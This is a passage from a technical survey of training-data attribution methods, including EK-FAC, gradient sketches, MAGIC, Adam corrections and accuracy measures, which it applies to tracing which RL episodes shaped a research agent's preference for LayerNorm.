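In the model with one weight, the gradients and the Hessian in the influence formula were single numbers. For a model with 30 billion weights, each gradient is a list of 30 billion numbers, and the Hessian has about $9 \times 10^{20}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Some methods multiply a gradient by the inverse Hessian without writing the Hessian down, but Sun and Valaee point out that doing this exactly can take more computation than retraining the model. The formula also needs a gradient for every training example, and at 16 bits per number each gradient takes up 60 gigabytes. TracIn doesn't use the Hessian, but it still needs these gradients.

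### EK-FAC

The usual way to avoid the full Hessian is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It exploits the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For each token $t$, the layer receives a list of activations $a_t$, and training computes $\delta_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The example's gradient for the whole weight matrix is a sum over its tokens:

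$$G = \sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$$

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set out the approximation, which goes like this:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a close relative that never has negative curvature. For a model that predicts the next token, it is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient for a next token sampled from the model's own predictions.
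2. Keep one block per layer, and set every entry that links two different layers to zero.
3. Approximate each block by a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$. Here $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$. The approximation would be exact if the activations and the output gradients varied independently.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and make them the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Pairing an eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$ gives a direction in the space of the layer's weights.
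5. Estimate the curvature along each direction. An older method, K-FAC, simply multiplies the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC expresses real gradients in these directions and takes the mean square of each coordinate, which gives a table of corrected eigenvalues, $\Lambda$.
6. Add a small constant $\lambda$, so that directions with almost no curvature don't dominate the scores, and divide:

$$H^{-1}G \approx Q_S \left[ \frac{Q_S^\top G \, Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda} \right] Q_A^\top$$

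The division is entry by entry. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with making influence functions viable for modern language models. Researchers now also use EK-FAC for large studies of small models, such as Dai and colleagues' study of five models of 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million training sentences.

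EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian practical to compute but doesn't reduce the work of computing gradients. When *LoRIF* tested it on GPT2-small with 233,000 training sequences, preparing the curvature took 7 hours. Scoring one batch of 487 queries took another 20 hours because EK-FAC recomputes every training gradient for each batch. Methods that had already stored compressed gradients scored the same batch in between three seconds and five minutes.

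### Compressing the gradients

A gradient sketch works because attribution scores are built from dot products, and a random projection roughly preserves those. Take a matrix $P$ of suitably scaled random numbers with $k$ rows and one column per weight. Then for any two gradients $g$ and $h$,

$$(Pg) \cdot (Ph) \approx g \cdot h$$

and one only has to store the $k$ numbers in $Pg$. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, projects the whole gradient like this. The drawback is the size of $P$. Compressing the 16.8 million weights of the layer above to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix of 69 billion entries.

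LoGra and TrackStar instead project each layer's gradient from both sides. One random matrix shrinks the 4,096 inputs to 64 and another shrinks the 4,096 outputs to 64. This again leaves $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ numbers, but the two matrices together have only about half a million entries. The software can also project each $a_t$ and $\delta_t$ before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) developed TrackStar because earlier methods were hard to apply to all of a model's pretraining data (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*).

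CountSketch assigns each coordinate of the gradient to a random bucket, gives it a random sign, and adds up the signed values in each bucket, so it doesn't need a projection matrix. Suppose $g = (3, 1, -2, 0)$ and $h = (1, 2, 0, 1)$, the first and third coordinates share a bucket, as do the second and fourth, and the signs are $+,-,-,+$. The sketches are $(5, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their dot product is 6, while that of $g$ and $h$ is 5. Coordinates that share a bucket cause errors, but the random signs make these errors cancel on average.

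Two recent methods compress further. *LoRIF* approximates each projected matrix as the product of a column and a row. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same approximation and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Heo and colleagues use EK-FAC and a sample of training gradients to choose which directions to keep, then store only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces the storage for each example from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes.

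It is also possible to get an exact dot product without building either gradient. Multiplying out the sums over tokens gives

$$\langle G, G' \rangle = \sum_t \sum_s (a_t \cdot a'_s)(\delta_t \cdot \delta'_s)$$

This is often called the ghost dot product. It compares every token of one example with every token of the other, so the computation grows with the square of the length. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this method is more efficient. For the layer above, storing the activations and output gradients takes less space than storing the gradient only for examples under 2,048 tokens. For an episode of 8,192 tokens, the activations and output gradients would take four times as much space as the gradient. The paper's software estimates the resources both methods need for each layer and uses the one that needs less.

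### The largest runs

| Work | Model | Training data scored | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRIF* | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 3.8 million examples, cut to 512 tokens | Two H200 GPUs, about 200 hours |
| *LoRIF* | OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.2 million examples, cut to 1,024 tokens | One H200, about 70 hours |
| Heo and colleagues | OLMo 2, 32 billion | 1,000 conversations | One B200, 0.25 seconds per 500 tokens |
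| Liu and colleagues | Qwen, 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens | Four H200s, a speed test |

The first row is the most relevant to a research agent, because that run used a model more than twice the size of Qwen3-30B and millions of examples. It took 400 GPU-hours, which is little compute for a company that trains such models. The 110-billion-parameter run shows that the software can handle a model of that size, but that run scored very little data.

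All four runs used a single checkpoint. Unrolled differentiation is more demanding, but it has now also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, trained low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) for the model on 130 million tokens, then differentiated through the whole training run of about 1,000 updates. The nanoGPT agent's run used a larger model but was much shorter, with 69 epochs and at most 72 million tokens of responses. Unrolling it looks feasible if one treats the recorded episodes as fixed data.

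Bergson is an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. It can store gradients on disk, or score each example as it goes and save only the scores. It can restrict gradients to an adapter, and EleutherAI describes multi-node runs on models with more than 70 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI's documentation, Bergson computes gradients with the Dr. GRPO loss if the dataset has a reward column. Unlike standard GRPO, Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so anyone tracing a standard GRPO run has to restore that division. Otherwise, episodes from groups with tiny differences in reward will look much less important than they were. Liu and colleagues' library can attach to an existing training loop, including one for reinforcement learning, without changing it.

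### Storage for 8,832 episodes

The nanoGPT run of Si and colleagues comes to 8,832 episodes if one includes the last group of 128, which only measures the final preference. The storage depends almost entirely on what one keeps for each episode:

| Stored for each episode | One episode | 8,832 episodes | The same at 10 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 30 billion numbers | 60 GB | 530 TB | 5,300 TB |
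| One number per 64 weights | 0.94 GB | 8.3 TB | 83 TB |
| Adapter gradient, 300 million numbers | 0.6 GB | 5.3 TB | 53 TB |
| Sketch of 65,536 numbers | 131 KB | 1.2 GB | 12 GB |

All the figures assume 16-bit numbers, and the adapter size is only an example. The top row applies only to a run that trained all the weights, and Si and colleagues' run probably did not.

The last column may also be unnecessary. Each episode normally enters training only once, so it needs only one gradient, taken at the weights of its own epoch. The target needs a gradient at each of the 69 epochs, which adds only 69 sketches. The run must save its weights at every epoch, which would take 41 gigabytes for the adapter in the table and about 4 terabytes for the full model.

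Storage may still be an obstacle, because the figure of 1.2 gigabytes assumes that 65,536 numbers per gradient are enough, and for a model of this size that is one number per 460,000 weights. Two unrelated gradients of length 1 have a dot product near zero, but after a random projection to 65,536 numbers the result is typically off by about 0.004. If the true dot product between an episode's gradient and the target's is smaller than that, the noise will hide it. *LoRIF* found that on GPT2-small, going from one number per 1,024 weights to one per 64 raised the correlation between predicted and actual retraining results from 0.14 to 0.31. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues' compressed scores were still getting closer to uncompressed EK-FAC at the largest storage budgets they tried.

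Even at one number per 64 weights, the whole run would take 8.3 terabytes, which fits on a few disks, so the conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin than at 1.2 gigabytes. A more sophisticated method can also use more space than it saves. Heo and colleagues' format would store all 8,832 episodes in about one gigabyte, but their 32-billion-parameter model also needed 481 gigabytes of shared matrices, however many examples it scored.

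With so few episodes, one can also compute each full gradient, take its dot product with the target's gradient, and discard it instead of storing it. At Heo and colleagues' speed, 8,832 episodes of 8,192 tokens would take about ten hours on one B200. This estimate is rough. It leaves out the time to process the prompt, which would raise it, and ignores that Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, which would lower it. By comparison, the experiments themselves took up to 29,000 GPU-hours. Stored sketches are mainly useful for trying many different targets, since each new batch of targets would otherwise take another ten hours.

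The inverse Hessian is also easier to compute with a small dataset. If one builds the curvature from the episodes' own gradients, as *LoRIF* and LoGra do, one can rewrite the inverse using only the dot products between pairs of those gradients, which fit in a table of 8,832 by 8,832 numbers, or about 0.3 gigabytes. Sun and Valaee derive a related form of the influence function whose computation grows with the size of the dataset instead of the model, though it only holds for models that behave almost linearly throughout training. All these shortcuts assume a fixed loss, which the agent's training never had.

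### Millions of episodes

A company might train an agent on a million episodes of 30,000 tokens each. Sketches of 65,536 numbers would then take up 131 gigabytes, but sketches with one number per 64 weights would take up 940 terabytes, so sketch size starts to matter. Computing the gradients at the same speed as before would take about 4,100 GPU-hours. That is practical once, but not for every new question, so storing the sketches is close to essential at this size.

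Most of the gradient computation repeats work already done during training, so a developer can save the gradients then. In a September 2025 update, EleutherAI's *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution* reported that this takes about 17% more time. Saving gradients during training also ensures that each one comes from the right version of the model. The developer has to plan for this in advance, though, because no one can compute an episode's gradient at an earlier epoch from the final weights alone.

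Another way to reduce computation is to add up gradients before scoring them. Wang and colleagues do this for categories of training data, so they multiply the inverse Hessian by one combined gradient instead of thousands. For the nanoGPT agent, one could add up the gradients by epoch or by type of idea. Each group would then get a single score, which wouldn't show whether one episode in the group was unusual.

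### Long episodes, few decisions

*LoRIF* kept its 70-billion-parameter run manageable by cutting every example to 512 tokens. This would work badly for a research agent. In the nanoGPT run, a response could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the reasoning came first, so the first 512 tokens might not contain the idea. Agents that write code need far more tokens, and Tian and Yang note that their version of the nanoGPT task requires tens of thousands.

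The episodes of an agent that runs its own experiments also contain error messages, training logs and file contents. The model didn't write these tokens, and training software usually leaves them out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to predict them. The attribution has to leave out the same tokens, or it will compute a gradient that training never used. *LoRIF* and Heo and colleagues do something similar with conversations, counting only the assistant's words. A log still affects the gradient, because the probability of the agent's next decision depends on how the model processed the log. The log's tokens therefore keep their terms in the sum $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$. The nanoGPT agent is a simpler case because it only wrote proposals and never saw output within an episode.

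The agent's choice of what to try may take up a sentence or two in thousands of tokens. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so the episode's gradient mixes the push towards LayerNorm with pushes towards every phrase and variable name around it. Boilerplate contributes less to the gradient than its length suggests, because a token the model was already almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero. Still, two episodes that tested different ideas can have similar gradients because their code looks alike.

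Bergson and dattri-LLM can score individual tokens, which helps show whether an episode's influence comes from its idea or its formatting. Storing a separate sketch of 65,536 numbers for every token would take about 9.5 terabytes for the nanoGPT run, so it makes sense to store sketches only for the episodes that already rank highest, or to score tokens without storing their sketches.

Length can also distort the ranking of whole episodes. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes earlier work in which uncorrected scores favoured long examples with large gradients over influential ones. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, therefore divides out the size of each gradient and compares only directions, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains. In GRPO, however, the size of an episode's gradient includes the size of its advantage, so after the division a crash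 with an advantage of −1.73 counts no more than a modest success with 0.55. Normalizing the gradient of the log-probability before multiplying by the advantage avoids this, but the score then measures relevance and no longer estimates how far the episode moved the target.

### Adam

The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent, where each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers train almost all large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

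$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) g^2$$

It then moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$, with a correction early in training. A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large.

Adam's rescaling can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose an episode pushes two weights by 0.5 and 0.02, and the target rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second. Without rescaling, the score is $0.5 - 0.02 = 0.48$, so the episode seems to support the target. If the gradients for these weights are typically about 1 and 0.01 in size, Adam divides the pushes by those sizes to get 0.5 and 2, and the score becomes $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$.

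The running averages also spread an episode's effect over time. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a tenth of an episode's gradient enters the current update and the rest enters later ones. The squared gradient stays in $v$ even longer, so an episode with a very large gradient reduces the effect of the episodes that follow it.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived an unrolled score that follows AdamW's updates. To compare it with the plain version, they removed examples from the step that used them and reran the rest of training. For GPT-2, the AdamW score raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. Both scores were less accurate at higher learning rates, but the AdamW score was the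 more accurate of the two in every setting.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that the simpler score keeps most of the practical benefit, citing results from LESS. But LESS was used to choose training data that improves a model, and replacing one good example with a similar one does little harm there. Such a swap matters more when the goal is to identify the episodes behind a preference, so the correction is worth making.

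It does require the values of $m$ and $v$ to be saved during training, because nobody can work them out from the final weights. Saving both once per epoch at 32 bits per number would take 2.4 gigabytes each time for an adapter of 300 million weights, or about 166 gigabytes over 69 epochs. For all 30 billion weights, that total would be close to 17 terabytes. If the training runs on another company's servers, as it did for Si and colleagues, the overseer also needs that company to provide these values.

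## How accurate are the scores when the training data is fixed?

An attribution score predicts the outcome of a training run that hasn't been done, so the obvious way to check the score is to do the run. This is easiest with a fixed dataset, because removing one example doesn't change the others.

### Measuring accuracy

One check is to measure the leave-one-out effects of some examples and compute their correlation with the scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Because single effects tend to drown in the chance differences between runs, most recent work instead removes many examples at once and computes the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. *MAGIC* sets out the steps:

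1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Retrain on each subset and measure the target.
3. Predict the target for each subset from the scores, usually by adding up the predicted effects of the removed examples.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average the result over all the targets of interest.

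An LDS can be perfect even when the predictions are inaccurate, because it measures only their order. In the four-episode model from earlier, dropping the episodes with gains of 2 and 1 gives an estimate of −0.33, while the influence function predicts −0.04. Dropping those with gains of 0 and −1 gives 1.00, against a prediction of 0.76. The influence function correctly orders all six subsets made by dropping two episodes, so its LDS is 1, but its predictions cover only 60% of the true range. In the *MAGIC* experiments, the predictions of two standard methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude.

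To see what a given LDS means in practice, suppose that the effects of single examples simply add up, that retraining involves no chance, and that scores and true effects follow a normal distribution. The correlation across random subsets is then the same as the correlation across single examples, and one can work out how good a list of top-ranked examples would be:

| LDS | Chance of ranking two subsets correctly | Share of the true top 1% that is in the predicted top 1% |
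|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.96 | 91% | 72% |

For the nanoGPT agent's 8,700 episodes, the top 1% is 87 episodes. The predicted top 87 would include about four of the true top 87 at an LDS of 0.25, and more than 60 at 0.96. Real effects are probably more lopsided than a normal distribution, which would make the few largest easier to find. Chance differences between runs also lower the LDS without making the scores less accurate. Even so, LoRIF's best correlation on GPT2-small, 0.31, is near the bottom of this table.

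### What influence functions predict

The influence formula assumes that training has found the one best set of weights. Neural networks have many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence functions and retraining to five sources:

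- Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula describes a small shift around the finished ones.
- The constant that the formula adds to the Hessian keeps the predicted weights close to the old ones.
- Training had not converged, so training further changes the model even if no example is missing.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

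Across their tasks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the added constant and the unfinished training. The straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse contributed much less. This suggested to them that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of something different, which is how the target changes when the finished model's loss on one example is raised while its weights and its predictions on the training data stay close to what they were.

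They tested this on five networks that classify handwritten digits, removing 20 examples one at a time. The correlation between influence functions and full retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. With the modified question as the reference, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The individual figures are rough because 20 removals per network is few, but the two ranges are far apart.

For a research agent, an influence score would therefore roughly estimate how the preference for LayerNorm would change if we made the finished agent slightly unlearn one episode. That is useful for editing the agent, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent would have developed the preference without that episode.

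### Small differences that grow

In the step-by-step version of the toy model, each later update shrank an earlier shift to 80% of its size. This factor of 0.8 is 1 minus the step size times the curvature, or $1 - 0.2 \times 1$. Neural networks also have directions with negative curvature. With a curvature of −1, the factor is 1.2, and after 20 steps the shift is 38 times its original size.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved an upper limit on how far two training runs can drift apart after a small change to the loss. The limit grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. When they trained BERT, a language model, to classify text and ResNet to classify images, the actual drift was also exponential.

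To test how this affects attribution, they took a checkpoint, computed influence scores there, and continued training with one example slightly down-weighted. They did this for 32 training examples and measured the loss on 16 test examples after every step. They kept the data in the same order each time, so reshuffling could not explain the results. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was never as high, and it also declined steadily.

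Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can only predict what happens over a limited number of further training steps. Within that limit, the scores are still useful. When BERT misclassified something, they relabelled the 50 most influential training examples and trained on them for up to 50 steps. This corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples of the same class. With ResNet, the advantage was only about 2%.

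### Working backwards through the run

The scores in that experiment came from a single checkpoint and did not account for the training steps that followed. *MAGIC* accounts for them by computing the exact derivative of the final target with respect to each example's weight. The method starts from the gradient of the target at the end of training and works backwards one update at a time. At each update, it computes how much the target would change if each example in that batch had counted slightly more. It then converts the gradient into one for the model's parameters before the update.

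This gives near-perfect predictions when little data is removed. With a random 1% of the data removed, *MAGIC* reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image model, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma-2B result is encouraging because Si and colleagues probably also used low-rank adaptation to train their agent's weights. The LDS falls when more of the data is removed, such as 20%, because the derivative is accurate only for small changes to the original run.

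For the scores to be accurate, the training run has to be deterministic, with the data order and all other random choices fixed. It also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight doesn't make the outcome jump. Many standard training setups are not smooth, but *MAGIC* reports that running a few hundred training steps first, and leaving them out of the attribution, is often enough to fix this. An agent built on a pretrained model may not need these extra steps. GRPO's limit on how far a response's probability can move might make training less smooth, because it abruptly switches off an episode's gradient, but the limit never takes effect if each group is used for a single update.

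In practice, scoring one target with *MAGIC* takes three to five times as long as training the model. For ResNet-9, this came to 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as *MAGIC* for a single target, but their running time hardly rises with more targets, while that of *MAGIC* rises in proportion. *MAGIC* suits a research preference well because the preference is a single number, even if it averages over hundreds of prompts. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which extends the approach to many targets, points out that the same scores also predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

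For the nanoGPT agent, computing the scores would take three to five times as much compute as the agent's weight updates, without repeating any experiments. The accuracy is harder to predict. The *MAGIC* tests removed data at random, so the effects of helpful and harmful examples partly cancelled out. An overseer would want to remove the episodes with the highest scores, whose effects are all in the same direction. That would change the model more than removing the same number at random, and the derivative might predict the change less accurately.

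### One run or many

*MAGIC* predicts how one particular training run would have ended. Training on the same data in a different order could produce an agent with a different preference, or one that learned the same preference from other episodes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* accounts for this variation by considering how removing an example would change the distribution of models that training could produce.

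On this view, the poor match between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining is mostly due to noise. In the experiment on concrete, averaging over hundreds of random seeds raised the correlation from near zero to almost 90%, even though the runs with and without an example used different seeds.

An analyst who looks only at averages can also miss important effects. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing an episode from a research agent's training data could have a similar effect. For example, if one early success were removed, half the runs might end in a strong preference for LayerNorm and half in a strong preference for something else, with the same average as before.

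*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also gives a partial answer to the objection that neural networks have no single optimum. If training is long, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and some further assumptions hold, the scores from unrolling converge to the ordinary influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On the concrete data, the two kinds of score reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. This helps explain why influence functions work at all on neural networks, but it is little help for the nanoGPT agent because the agent's preference formed over just 68 epochs.

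To explain why this agent prefers LayerNorm, an overseer needs to look at the training run that produced it. The average over many runs is more relevant for deciding whether to leave some episodes out when training the next agent. *MAGIC* can estimate this average too, by averaging its scores over several seeds, but each seed requires another training run.

### Examples the model has already learned

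Gradient-based scores also tend to miss examples the model fits well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* with a task that should have been very easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 images were clearly the cause.

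They then used several attribution methods to find which training images were behind the classification of a new zero. Across 30 networks, no method consistently put the handwritten zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often thousands of times smaller than the loss on the photographs. A small loss means a small gradient, which means a low score. TracIn did better than influence functions because it also uses checkpoints from early in training, when the zeros still had a high loss.

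Comparing only the directions of the gradients, as LESS does, improved the ranking of the zeros for every method. In one case, the measure of ranking quality improved by a factor of 25.

The same problem would affect an agent that already proposes LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging 93% of the time. At the final weights, another LayerNorm proposal is already likely, so its gradient is small. The episodes that taught the habit could therefore rank below unusual ones that had little to do with it. This is another reason to compute each episode's gradient at the weights of its own epoch, when the habit was still forming.

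### Groups of examples

Influence functions score a group by adding up its members' scores, as *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains, but real effects don't add up this way. In the four-episode model, removing the gain of 2 lowers the estimate by 0.40 and removing the gain of 1 lowers it by 0.15, for a total of 0.55, but removing both lowers it by 0.73. Adding up even perfect leave-one-out effects would underestimate the joint effect by a quarter, because the two episodes overlap.

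The usual way to find the most influential group is to take the examples with the highest individual scores. This assumes that the examples' effects add up, which *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies as a serious weakness. Adding individual scores is least accurate for the top-ranked examples because they tend to resemble each other.

There are two kinds of correction. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) improves the estimate of how the weights move when a group disappears, though this estimator does worse on neural networks than on linear models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead allows for curvature in the target function. If $\delta$ is the predicted change in the weights and $H_f$ the Hessian of the target, it adds the term

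$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta$$

to the usual sum. This term splits into one contribution for every pair of examples, so it can show which ones overlap. On six combinations of dataset and model, the largest being ResNet-9, the corrected scores tracked actual retraining substantially better than plain sums. It would not help in the four-episode model, where the target is the weight itself and has no curvature. The whole error there lies in how far the weight moves.

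### Do the top-ranked examples show the behaviour?

An overseer will mostly read the top-ranked episodes, and wants to know whether they are relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on GPT-2-type language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, they trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences containing that pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences were evidently responsible for those correct answers. Then they checked whether attribution ranked those sentences highly.

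The filtering worked well for most of the grammar patterns. In one pattern, words like "anymore" can appear in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. For facts, removing the sentences that mentioned both entities in the fact lowered accuracy by less than four points. This left only 52 usable facts for the model trained on general text and 261 for the one trained on Wikipedia.

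They compared TrackStar and K-FAC with GradSim, which compares gradients without any curvature correction. For the largest models, the best results were:

| What they traced | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| "Not … anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
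| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. In most settings, the methods gave higher scores on average to sentences with the pattern than to other sentences, so the scores are informative. However, the reliability of a top-ten list varies greatly with what is being traced.

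Many of the sentences without the pattern were still related to it, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for "The boy hurt himself", and a model may well learn from these, so they aren't necessarily mistakes. In the study of indirect evidence, Dai and colleagues found that removing such sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The results for facts are less reassuring. In the Wikipedia model's top ten lists from K-FAC, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two parties to the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a verb, like a place name with a date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling gradients to the same length, which they did so that examples wouldn't be overlooked, but which also gives a single word more weight in a very short text.

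Their results also support using the log-odds between two alternatives as the target function. The figures in the table come from ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. For "anymore" and "himself", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant data.

Keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly and matched the best attribution method on questions like "Which girls ran?", but did worse on everything else. For the nanoGPT agent, a text search would quickly find every episode that mentions LayerNorm. Attribution is worth the effort only if it can show which of these episodes mattered, or find influential episodes that never mention LayerNorm.

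The study used small models, one random seed and patterns that plausibly depend on specific sentences. A broad research preference probably depends less on specific episodes than grammar does on words like "himself", so the scores may be less accurate for such a preference than these results suggest.

### Adding up scores by category

If single scores are unreliable, combining them may help. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech did this to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in Olmo 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they scored about 5.68 million of the model's 1.26 billion training documents and combined the scores into one for each of 576 categories of topic and format. Social reasoning relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other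 writing about people. The kinds of text behind knowledge of social science were more like those behind knowledge of science and engineering.

Averaging over almost 10,000 documents per category reduces independent random errors by a factor of about 100. Averaging over a group of 128 episodes reduces them by a factor of only about 11. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the documents in a category share. For example, if short documents get inflated scores, the average for a category of short documents will be too high however many there are.

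As a causal check, Matlin and Chakraborty also made Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the ranking of documents within literature, at least for groups of documents. It doesn't show whether literature matters more than other categories, because both sets were literature. Unlearning also changes a model that has already been trained, so the result could differ from that of training without those documents.

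### When no single example matters

Even a perfect method could find nothing if no single training example made a difference. Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT found signs of this in image generators, in a paper in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. To avoid retraining, they built each generator from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. They removed an image by switching off the components trained on it. The remaining model had never used the image, so the removal was exact.

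WebWire's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a press release on the study, reports results for 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, the researchers looked for the training image whose removal changed it most and measured that change. The greatest change shrank as the dataset grew, following a power law. At large scales, even removing all the images by one artist often made no difference. The same trend appeared in 1,282 models trained the ordinary way on small datasets, so the generators' unusual design doesn't seem to be the cause. The trend also persisted when the researchers removed a fixed share of the data instead of a single image.

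The nanoGPT agent's 8,700 episodes are well within that range of sizes, but single episodes could still matter more than single images, because GRPO weights episodes unequally, whereas image training normally gives every example the same weight. If one proposal in a group of 128 crashes and the others all earn the same reward, the crash has an advantage of −11.3 and each of the others has 0.09. In the actual run, the average rewards suggest that a fifth or more of the proposals still failed near the end, which makes the weights much more even, at about −2 for a failure and 0.5 for a success. Log-odds are also a more sensitive target than the finished pictures Dai and Gifford checked for changes, because they can reveal a shift in the agent's preference long before any proposal changes.

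Repetition has the opposite effect, because if one of the 51 proposals for LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging in the first group had been missing, 50 others would have remained.

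## What changes when the model generates its own training data?

In the tests described so far, removing an example left the rest of the training data unchanged, but when an agent learns from its own experiments, removing one can change the data that comes after it. If an early LayerNorm experiment had crashed instead of succeeding, the nanoGPT agent would have become less likely to propose LayerNorm. The next group of 128 proposals would probably have included LayerNorm less often, and the groups after that would have differed too. An episode therefore affects the final agent both directly, by changing its weights, and indirectly, because the changed weights alter which experiments the agent runs and learns from next.

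### Replay and recollection

We can work out what would have happened without an episode in two ways. In a replay, we skip the episode and retrain on the same later episodes as before. In a recollection, we skip it and let the changed model propose new experiments from then on. The two are identical with a fixed dataset, because the model doesn't affect what it trains on next. Methods such as *MAGIC* and unrolled differentiation predict the result of a replay, so they can predict that result almost perfectly and still be wrong about a recollection.

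*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) works out how much the two can differ. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the learner acts, observes the outcome and updates. Each update has a weight, normally 1. If one round's weight is set to 0, the learner still observes the outcome but doesn't learn from it. Everything up to and including that round otherwise stays as it happened. The recollection effect is the resulting change in the average final measurement across all the ways training could continue.

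### A bandit with two rounds

A bandit is a learning problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, that pay rewards at fixed rates. We can think of arm 1 as proposing LayerNorm and arm 0 as proposing something else. Let $p_t$ be the probability of choosing arm 1 in round $t$. Rege uses this update:

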